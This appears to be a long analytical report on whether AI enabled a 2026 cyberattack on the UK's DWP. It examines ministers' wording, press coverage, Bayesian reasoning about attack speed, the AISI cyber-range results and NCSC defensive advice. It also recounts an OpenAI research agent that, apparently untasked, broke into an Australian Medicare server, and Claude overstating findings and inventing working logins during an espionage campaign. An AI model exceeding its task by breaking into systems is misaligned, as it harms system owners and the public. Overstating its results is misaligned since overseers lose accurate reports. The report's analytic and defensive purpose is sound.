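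He may also have had better evidence that he could not discuss. The phrase "what I can say" fits this, and investigators have good reasons to hide their findings from attackers. But secrecy better explains why a government would withhold details than why it would sound less sure than it is. McFadden could have said "we know" instead of "we believe" without revealing anything about the investigation.

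Or Burnham may have shortened his own point. People speaking live often start with a careful sentence and then refer back to it in fewer, blunter words. The wording of the statements supports this. "Speed and nature" appears in both his answer and the press release, which suggests that officials had prepared the phrase. "Confirming" appears in neither the release nor the sentence of McFadden's that the press quoted.

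Burnham had clearly prepared for the session. He told Byrne that he had taken "considerable advice" and was not giving "off-the-cuff comments". He was talking about AI safety in general, not about DWP, but the attack was certain to come up, and it would be odd if his officials had not prepared his remarks on that too.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of the first and the last: Burnham meant to announce an assessment, but the short version sounded like a finding. This judgement is based on the wording alone, and the government could disprove it by publishing the evidence it had on 30 November.

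The state of the investigation also supports the weaker reading. In its press release, Downing Street said that Burnham had ordered an urgent investigation into "the cause of the incident". Investigators had been at work for about four days and had not yet established the cause when he used the word "confirming". He was not contradicting himself, since a government can learn that an attack was unusually fast before it learns how the attackers got in.

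McFadden's sentence is probably the best one to quote as the government's position. He spoke later, as the minister responsible, in a formal statement to the Commons, and his claim is stronger than Downing Street's but weaker than the one in Burnham's second sentence. Burnham's first sentence is more useful for judging whether the claim is true, because it is the only one of his two that includes a reason.

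### How the headlines carried it

Most of the early coverage came out within an hour of Downing Street's press release, and some of it mixed Burnham's weaker and stronger wording. At 3.49pm, Self (2026), in *Burnham*, wrote that the Prime Minister had "confirmed" that the attack was "enabled using AI tools". Burnham used the phrase "enabled using AI tools" at the beginning of his answer, in the sentence where he said "does indicate", but Self took the verb from the end. The article later reports that the speed and nature of the attack "indicated" the use of AI.

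A few minutes later, The News International's *Andy Burnham unveils AI safety principles after confirming DWP cyberattack was AI-enabled* (2026) described AI's role with three degrees of certainty. The headline is the firmest, with Burnham "confirming" that the attack was AI-enabled. In the line below it, the speed and nature of the attack "suggested AI involvement", and in the opening sentence, the attackers "likely" used AI tools.

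The Associated Press wrote that Burnham "disclosed" that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", in a report carried by ABC News as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Like "confirmed", "disclosed" implies that the claim is true, whereas "said" would have attributed the claim to Burnham without endorsing it.

News reports varied in how firmly they stated the claim, and later ones were not always firmer. At 8.39 that evening, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported Burnham as saying that the attack "appeared to involve AI tools", which is weaker than anything he is known to have told the committee. The next day, Martin put "Prime Minister says" in his headline, quoted both of Burnham's sentences, and noted that other government statements had not confirmed the claim. Faisal used "confirms" in a headline the same day.

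Reports also made small changes to the reason Burnham gave. Faisal paraphrased him as citing the "speed and scale" of the attack, just before quoting him on its "speed and nature". "Scale" would mean that the attackers targeted many systems or accounts at once, which Burnham did not claim. Constantin's article begins with AI tools having "helped hackers", which implies that people were carrying out the attack themselves, though the government had left that open.

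Burnham did use the word, so the headlines that said "confirms" were not false. But they left out that he had started with an inference and added nothing to it before calling it a confirmation. Nearly all of the many articles saying the government "confirmed" an AI-enabled attack go back to this one answer.

### What ministers left out

Ministers gave no public account of several things that would normally accompany a claim like this:

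- They did not name any AI tool or model, or say whether it was a commercial chatbot, a model that anyone can download, or something the attackers had built. Faisal mentions two open-source tools, Artex and Cairn, about which a government cyber security unit had given an earlier warning. Nothing in the article connects either of them to DWP.
- They did not say what the AI did, or whether a person or an AI agent led the attack.
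- They did not say which organisation made the assessment. The NCSC can compare an attack with others it has seen, while DWP's own security staff know what normal activity on their systems looks like. Readers would want to know which of these kinds of knowledge the government was relying on, or whether it had both.
- They did not name anyone as responsible.

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, objected to the government's emphasis on AI. Faisal quotes her as saying that the "AI hack into DWP was done by humans". She was almost certainly right if she meant that people chose to attack the department, even if an agent then carried out every step. If she meant that people typed the commands themselves, she was claiming to know something the government had not made public. Either way, she accepted that it was an "AI hack", so she disagreed with Burnham about who deserved the blame.

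The Associated Press reported on 30 November that the authorities had not yet determined who was behind the attack. McFadden declined to name an attacker in the Commons and said that attribution would take time. Such delays are normal because attackers usually route their traffic through other people's computers, and investigators have to be sure before they accuse a foreign state or charge anyone.

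The public may never get the answers. According to KBY Technologies' summary of a report in The Register, McFadden also refused to promise full disclosure of the attack's cost and the number of people affected. The risk of helping future attackers is a fair reason to keep quiet about an unrepaired weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the agency that made the assessment or how confident it was.

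## Can the speed and nature of an attack show that AI was used?

Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because software without AI also works much faster than people. It is stronger evidence when the attackers also adapt within seconds to what they find. The only reason Burnham gave for the government's claim was the "speed and nature" of the activity, and he did not explain what he meant by "nature". The government may have a good case if he meant rapid adaptation, but its case is much weaker if he only meant something like a large number of attempts.

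### What investigators can observe

DWP's investigators would mostly work from the department's activity records and any files the attackers left behind. These records show what an attacker did but rarely how they decided to do it, so to judge whether AI was involved, investigators have to consider what else could have left the same traces. The last column of this table gives rough judgements.

| What investigators might find | What else could explain it | How strongly it points to AI |
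|---|---|---|
| A very large number of actions in a short time | Ordinary scripts and scanners | Weakly |
| Quick, suitable changes of approach when something fails | A script whose author foresaw the problem, or a well-prepared team | Fairly strongly, if it happens many times |
| Code or text in a style typical of AI models | The attackers copied it from someone who had used AI | Strongly that AI wrote it, weakly that AI ran the attack |
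| Connections from a server that runs an AI hacking tool | Someone working by hand from the same server | Strongly |
| Attack software that sends requests to an AI model | Very little | Very strongly |
| An AI company's records of the attackers' requests | Very little, if the times and targets match | Very strongly, and they also show what the AI did |

It is easy to read too much into the style of an attacker's code. AI models often add comments explaining each step of a program, which a criminal in a hurry would probably leave out. But many programmers now use AI for routine work, and attackers borrow tools from each other, so a neatly commented script may only show that someone, not necessarily the attacker, had a chatbot's help with it.

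Recognising a particular tool is much better evidence, and at least one government agency can do it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tracks servers around the world that run AI-enabled hacking tools, according to its *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). It associated about 46% of the infrastructure it had identified with a tool called ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. If one of those servers connects to a victim's systems, investigators have a specific reason to suspect AI, however fast the attack was.

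If the attackers used a model that runs on an AI company's own computers, the company can see more than the victim, because it may hold the instructions they typed and the model's replies. If they downloaded a model and ran it themselves, no company has that record. The victim sees only the resulting actions, so DWP might find no trace of AI in its logs even if an AI agent had carried out the whole attack.

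### Why adaptation is better evidence than speed

Attackers had very fast software long before they had useful AI. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security distinguishes automated scanning by China-linked groups from activity that uses AI-enabled tools, although both are fast.

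A simple script is fast because it follows fixed instructions. If a request for information returns an unexpected error message, the script repeats the request or moves on to the next item in its list. A person reads the message, perhaps looks it up, and tries something more suitable a few minutes later. An AI agent can respond to the error as the person would, but within a few seconds.

One quick recovery of this kind is weak evidence of AI, since the script's author may have planned for that error. Fifty in an hour, each suited to a different error, would be hard to explain without AI. The most useful measurement is therefore how long the attacker takes to respond sensibly to new information, and the total number of actions matters much less.

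The total length of an attack can also be misleading. In November the FBI warned that some intrusions using ARTEX had gone from initial targeting to administrator-level control in under three hours (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). But an experienced person who already has an administrator's password could be just as quick.

Burnham's remark also covered only what officials saw once the attack was apparent. Intruders could have worked slowly until then and run a prepared script at the end, when they no longer minded being noticed. DWP would have seen the same sudden burst of activity.

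A slow attack would have been poor evidence that people did the work by hand, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice can tell an AI agent to wait between steps.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the claim was before the evidence, and how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Every number in this example is made up to show how the calculation works.

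Suppose that 50 of 100 serious attacks on government departments are AI-enabled, and that 60% of those look "very fast" to the defenders. Suppose also that 30% of the 50 attacks without AI look very fast, because the attackers used ordinary scripts. Then 30 AI-enabled attacks and 15 others look very fast, so the chance that a very fast attack involved AI is 30 out of 45, or 67%.

The attack's speed raises the chance that AI was used modestly, from 50% to 67%, because a very fast attack is only twice as likely with AI as without it.

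Now suppose the defenders see an attack that is both fast and adaptive, and that 40% of AI-enabled attacks look like this but only 5% of other attacks do. This combination is then eight times as common in AI-enabled attacks as in others, so the chance that AI was used rises from 50% to 89%. The table repeats both calculations for different starting probabilities.

| Chance of AI before looking at this attack | After seeing "very fast" | After seeing "fast and adaptive" |
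|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

If AI-assisted attacks are already common, as in the bottom row, the government could be right that AI was used against DWP without having learned much from the attack itself. An official who thought AI use 80% likely before examining the attack would raise that to 89% because of its speed, but most of that confidence would come from what was happening to other organisations.

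On the scale that British intelligence assessments use, 67% counts as "likely". Only one figure in the table passes the 95% needed for "almost certain", and it is based on both a high starting point and the stronger evidence. On these figures, speed alone would support Downing Street's word, "suggested", much better than "confirming".

A real assessment would be harder in two ways. First, the answer depends on what "AI-enabled" includes. If it covers an attacker who only used a chatbot to write an email, the starting figure should be higher, but speed counts for less because a chatbot-written email doesn't make the rest of the attack faster. If 80% of attackers use AI for something, and 40% of their attacks look very fast, compared with 30% of other attacks, then seeing a very fast attack raises the probability that AI was used only from 80% to 84%.

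Investigators might also double count evidence by listing the number of login attempts, the short time between them and the number of systems involved as three separate signs of AI. A single ordinary script could produce all three, so together they should not count for much more than one.

### A case with published evidence

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released far more detail about an earlier case. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It used Claude to carry out much of the work.

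DWP could see what happened on its own systems, while Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do across all their targets. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. It acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, not of other companies' models.

Anthropic concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking at a target to breaking into it. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second. The company wrote that this pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

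This resembles Burnham's argument, but the company had less to prove. It already knew that the attackers were using AI because their requests had gone to Claude. It needed the speed only to work out how closely people were directing the AI, since nobody can read and answer several results a second. Burnham was using speed to show that AI was used at all, so he also had to rule out ordinary scripts.

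Anthropic could also see something no victim could have, which was that Claude was taking in far more data than it was writing out. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude was sorting through the stolen information itself, not writing explanations for a person to read.

The company did not say what its 80% to 90% figure was a percentage of, so the figure is less precise than it looks. In one of its examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share in that example would be about 3% or 4%, compared with the 10% to 20% that the company gave overall. The company may have counted something other than time, or included stages that needed more attention from people.

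It also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who led the company's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. CyberScoop counted at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

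The timing also pointed to human involvement. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off, and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. This schedule was a small part of the company's case for blaming China. An attack can follow a human schedule even when its second-by-second activity looks automated, so investigators at DWP would need to examine both the daily pattern and the speed of individual actions.

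Claude made mistakes that a careful person might not. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. A defender might notice repeated attempts to use login details that never existed, but ordinary password guessing can look much the same.

### What critics said was missing

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These are technical details, such as the internet addresses or files that attackers used, which other organisations can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also lists them first among the missing details. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, but did not want to release them to the public.

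Beaumont also complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. This is a fair point about how dangerous the attack was, but a weaker one about whether AI carried it out. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, made this distinction in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, calling the attacks themselves "trivial" but finding it alarming that the AI had largely organised them itself.

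Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cyber security agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attack. But she wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had speeded up, which the attackers could have done "with standard tooling", how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the AI's work had been.

Her question applies even more to the DWP attack. The company had the attackers' requests to its own model and published the number of targets, an estimate of the AI's share of the work and a description of each stage. Experienced people still thought it had not shown enough. By December 2026 the British government had published none of these details, so the public had much less evidence to judge than in the 2025 case. The government may have evidence just as good as the company's, and unlike the company, it was not marketing an AI product.

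### Canada and the European Commission

Two other governments made similar claims within a fortnight of Burnham's. Canada made its claim on the same day as he did, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026). The statement hedges its AI claim with "appears to be", dates the unauthorised activity to "the past several weeks", and says that other organisations in Canada and around the world had detected similar incidents. It includes no evidence for the AI claim.

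Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, repeated the "appears" wording the same day in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). Anand was more direct about the break-in, calling it a "breach" of NEXCOL, the permit system that Canada had briefly taken offline, and told officials to contact the users affected. NEXCOL was the main target, according to Trinh (2026), in *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada*. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that some data had been compromised, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026). The Canadian government was firmer than the British one about the damage.

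Canada may also have better evidence than it has released. Nine days earlier, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had disclosed that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. If one of those servers had connected to NEXCOL, the agency would have had good reason to suspect AI without measuring the attack's speed. The government has not said that this happened. Its statement cites the agency's work only to explain that attackers in general are using these tools more.

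The European Commission, the EU's executive, made the strongest claim that AI was used. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists on 19 November, "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) also quotes him using the phrase "AI-generated cybercampaign". That phrase could mean that AI planned the whole attack, but he is not reported to have said anything else that strong.

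Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, a detail British ministers did not give, but he would not name it, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). An anonymous EU official told Politico that the tool was ARTEX and that CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, had identified it. The Commission did not confirm the name. If the official is right, CERT-EU recognised a known tool, which is better evidence of AI use than the speed of an attack.

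The Commission also had more time. It detected the attack on 22 October and spoke four weeks later, after journalists had found out, whereas Burnham spoke about four days after DWP first noticed anything. That may be enough time to recognise a familiar tool, but it's early to be sure about an unfamiliar one.

No government has linked the three attacks, and KBY Technologies, citing The Register, noted on 1 December that none of the three governments had named the AI tools involved. The attacks were close together, and Canada and DWP probably noticed their intruders within about a day of each other. But even if all three attacks used ARTEX, one of the two tools that Faisal mentioned in an article about DWP, unrelated groups could have carried them out, because thousands of people have copied the tool.

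According to Martin, ARTEX relies on commercial AI models. If the DWP attackers used it, the company that supplied the model might have records of the requests. Investigators could ask for those records to check what the tool did.

### Why a government might keep the evidence back

The main reason is that attackers read the news, and if a government describes the pattern that exposed them, they can slow down, change tools or delete traces that investigators have not yet copied. This matters most in the first days, when defenders may not know whether they have removed the attackers completely. When asked why the Commission had kept quiet for four weeks, Regnier said that publicising its defensive measures could make them less effective. McFadden made a similar argument about DWP.

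Early findings can also be wrong. Investigators who see thousands of rapid actions on the first night may suspect an AI agent, then find a week later that it was an ordinary script. Writing about the 2025 espionage case, SC Media said that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that governments have to coordinate before they blame anyone in public. These are equally good reasons to delay publishing evidence and to delay announcing a conclusion, but the government did not delay its announcement.

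The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some details than for others. An internet address or a description of a particular alarm could help the attackers. Knowing whether investigators had recognised a tool or were relying on speed and behaviour alone would help them much less. Regnier disclosed about as much when he said the tool was publicly available. His disclosure still carried some risk, because attackers who learn that defenders can spot their tool may switch to another.

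A government can also share evidence privately, as the AI company did in 2025 when it gave indicators to other firms. This helps other organisations protect themselves and lets some outside specialists check the claim. It helps the public less, because they would have to trust those specialists instead of ministers.

### What outside experts have said about DWP

By early December, no independent expert was known to have examined the evidence behind Burnham's claim. Specialists mostly commented on AI and cyberattacks in general, and often assumed the claim was true. David Knott, the former government technology chief, suspected an attack before DWP confirmed one, but he was not commenting on whether AI was used.

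Louis Mosley of Palantir, the US data company, described the attack as a wake-up call, according to AIAIAI.FYI. He said that AI models find weaknesses faster than defenders can catch them, and that defence still works at "analogue speed". He may be right about the balance between attackers and defenders, but that would be equally true if someone had attacked DWP without AI. Palantir has more than £600 million in contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and UK police forces, so it has a commercial interest in how the government responds.

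KBY Technologies thought readers should take Burnham's AI label "as a statement about speed, not about a new kind of attack". It compared his remarks with the Canadian government's, which also stressed that AI gives defenders less time. KBY had only ministers' words and press reports to work from, so it could interpret what Burnham meant but not check whether he was right. Its interpretation is sensible for an organisation deciding what to do next, because fixing known weaknesses sooner would help against a fast attack whether or not AI was behind it.

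## How far had AI changed cyberattacks by late 2026?

By late 2026, attackers were using AI to find and exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply than people could by hand. The NCSC warned of a rise in such attacks on 24 November, probably two days before DWP detected the intruders, so Burnham's claim was plausible before anyone examined the evidence. The public statements show that AI-assisted attacks were growing but not what share of all attacks they made up, so it is hard to say how plausible the claim was.

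### The NCSC's warning

The NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI agent run ordinary hacking tools. Developers made this software for red teaming, where a security team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weak points. Attackers were combining it with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

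The NCSC said the main framework in use was ARTEX, the tool that an EU official had named in the European Commission case. It also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, but said that particular tools come and go. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the incidents involved automated attempts on many of an organisation's internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some incidents caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that a person or an AI agent could use later.

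None of the weaknesses were new, and attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them. But the NCSC thought the frameworks had advantages over unaided people because they work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. It gave the example of a forgotten key, a secret code that lets one program into another, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

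The agency also called this activity noisy, meaning defenders can easily detect it, at least until someone builds a stealthier framework. A noisy agent working through DWP's public services would fit Burnham's phrase "speed and nature" well, but ordinary scanners are noisy too, so the fit is only weak evidence that the attack was AI-enabled.

### What the November count can show

Burnham told MPs that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, the November figure was more than six times the monthly average from May to October. Neither Constantin, who reported the remark, nor Martin, in the article on the NCSC's warning, gives a total, so there could have been seven reports in November after six in the previous six months, or 700 after 600.

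Even with the totals, the comparison would be hard to interpret without knowing how the NCSC compiled it:

- **What it counted.** "AI-assisted" could cover only attacks by agents, or also a fraudulent email that someone wrote with a chatbot.
- **Who decided that AI was involved.** The NCSC relies partly on victims to report attacks. It may have checked each one for signs of a known framework, or accepted the victim's own judgement.
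- **Whether people were looking harder.** The NCSC, the FBI and Canada's cyber security agency all issued warnings about these tools in November. Organisations that had just learned what to look for would report more cases even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Earlier official statements make a sudden jump somewhat surprising. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on 3 November that software companies were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, since AI-assisted attacks would then increase without raising the total.

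The share of attacks that involve AI matters more than the growth rate for judging Burnham's claim about DWP. Suppose organisations reported 200 serious attacks in November. If 10 involved AI, up from eight in the previous six months, the share would be 5%, and if 100 did, up from 80, it would be 50%. Burnham's comparison would be true in both cases. Using the made-up figures from the earlier worked example, fast and adaptive behaviour would raise the chance that AI was involved from 50% to 89%, but from 5% to only about 30%.

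A share as low as 5% seems unlikely because agencies in several countries were warning about the same few tools. The government could replace this guesswork by publishing the monthly counts, the definition and the total number of reports.

### AISI's hardest test

AISI measures models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, along a route the designers planted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

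AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

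| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes, shown in the top row, are hard to explain by luck. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

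The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A setup mistake by AISI also gave the models wider initial access to the range's internal systems than planned, though no usernames or passwords. The results are therefore better evidence of how models move through a network once inside than of how they break in. They don't show how a model would fare against defenders who disconnect their systems within hours, as DWP appears to have done.

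AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this network required. The security company Irregular separately tested the older Astra model on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did much better than the comparison model on all but the hardest level, "Elite", where neither model solved a single challenge.

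AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI told The Guardian that it tightened those safeguards before launch and vets users who want broader access. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out only about nine days before DWP detected the attack. The DWP attackers could have got hold of it, but the frameworks in the NCSC's warning work with much more ordinary models.

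Downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, were six to 10 months behind on cyber tasks in 2025, according to AISI. The lag has since narrowed to between four and six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), though The Decoder reports about seven months on The Last Ones. If the lag holds, downloadable models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps.

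Open models can also be very cheap. A long run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A weaker model may never break into a hard network, but an attacker looking for any organisation with an old flaw can try another target.

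### The NCSC's advice on 1 December

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the same day, in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Much of its advice, as KBY Technologies describes it, concerns what organisations leave reachable from the internet:

- Remove internet access from anything that does not need it, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private company network.
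- Install security fixes on what stays exposed "within hours (rather than days)", and monitor it continuously.
- Replace or disconnect exposed legacy systems that staff cannot scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that someone may already have broken in.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a check on the user's own device, or else require a second proof of identity. Keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack.

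The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. But it said the test results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but that only helps if someone responds in time.

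The NCSC's two statements, made a week apart, describe different kinds of attack. In November it reported that real attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with common tools. On 1 December it responded to a laboratory result in which the best models found a new route through a better-defended network. The DWP attack was probably more like those in the November warning, but in 2027 departments may face attacks like the one in the laboratory.

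### Less time to fix known flaws

When a software company finds a flaw, it usually publishes a patch, an update that removes it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch fixed, write code that exploits the flaw and search for organisations that have not updated. Each step used to take a skilled person's time, which gave organisations a chance to install the patch first.

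If a department takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers take 10 days to start using the flaw, the department is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the department is exposed for 13 days, more than three times as long, even though its staff work as fast as before. To get back to four days of exposure, they would have to install the patch within five days. This hypothetical example shows why the NCSC now talks about hours.

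Patching quickly is also risky. Staff usually test an update first because a faulty one can break the system it is meant to protect. If that system pays benefits, the failure could do as much harm as an attack. Taking a system off the internet reduces the need to rush, since an attacker must first get into the network another way. But a department cannot do that with a website that claimants need to use.

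Some weaknesses have no patch, such as a password left in a public file or a forgotten test server. Organisations often got away with these because nobody had the patience to look for them. Launching the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Britain faced a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He said this was because attackers could now find such long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale, rather than because AI had created new kinds of attack.

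The NCSC had already forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 19 June, a few months before the DWP attack, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Apparently nobody had told it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November.

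Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare site. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

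OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it four days after that.

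The Australian government disclosed the breach on 24 September and said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*), and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

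The reassurance about personal data resembles DWP's, but more evidence supported it. OpenAI had records of its own agent's activity and told Services Australia that it had found no sign of access to patient records. DWP had to use the traces on its own systems to work out what unknown attackers had done.

In similar cases over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

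The Medicare breach makes it more plausible that an AI agent could get into a department's systems through a public website. It is weaker evidence about who attacked DWP or why, because McFadden described the DWP attack as deliberate and malicious, whereas nobody is known to have chosen Medicare as a target. An agent that strayed from its task could look malicious to the people defending a system, so investigators might need an AI company's records to tell whether an attack was deliberate.

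### AI used in defence

AI also helps defenders, mainly by finding flaws before attackers do. Horne said AI was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

These fixes protect only the organisations that install them, and each one gives attackers a clue about where to look for flaws in systems that lack it. Better flaw-finding could therefore put a department that is slow to update at greater risk in the short term. Over time, it should help everyone by leaving fewer flaws for attackers' AI to find.

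Defenders can also use AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In an AISI experiment, a model found that an ordinary user of a cloud system could reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of AI processing. At that price a department could afford to repeat the work often, but it would need staff to fix what the model found.

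Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely, and that autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. The consequences of mistakes support this view. An attacker's agent that misreads an error message can try again, but a defensive agent at DWP that mistook a busy Monday for an attack and closed Universal Credit would cause the same outage that claimants suffered in November.

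## How well defended was the department before the attack?

By January 2026, auditors, MPs and ministers agreed that government departments were poorly defended against cyberattacks. More than half of DWP's software applications were old or poorly maintained, but the department had money and a plan to replace the riskiest, and it had prepared for an attack. No public source shows whether the attackers exploited a weakness or, if so, which one.

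### What the auditors found

The most detailed public assessment is the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), which came out 22 months before the attack. It covers departments and their agencies, but not systems that hold secret material.

Until April 2023, departments assessed themselves against a list of minimum security measures. The Cabinet Office, which then ran cyber policy across government, used their answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022. The auditors considered the data limited and subjective.

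A scheme called GovAssure then replaced these questionnaires. It works roughly like this:

1. A department picks out the IT systems that its most important services depend on.
2. It agrees with officials at the centre of government how well protected those systems should be, using a framework from the NCSC. A department that hostile states are likely to target needs stronger protection.
3. The department assesses its systems, and independent reviewers check the results.
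4. The department and the central officials agree a plan to fix the most urgent problems.

In the first year, which ended in July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems. Reviewers checked 58 of them, so for about one system in five the only evidence was still the department's own opinion. They found several basic protections at a low standard across departments, including:

- **Asset management**, which means knowing what hardware and software you have. Staff can't update a server they have forgotten about.
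- **Protective monitoring**, or watching systems for signs of an intruder.
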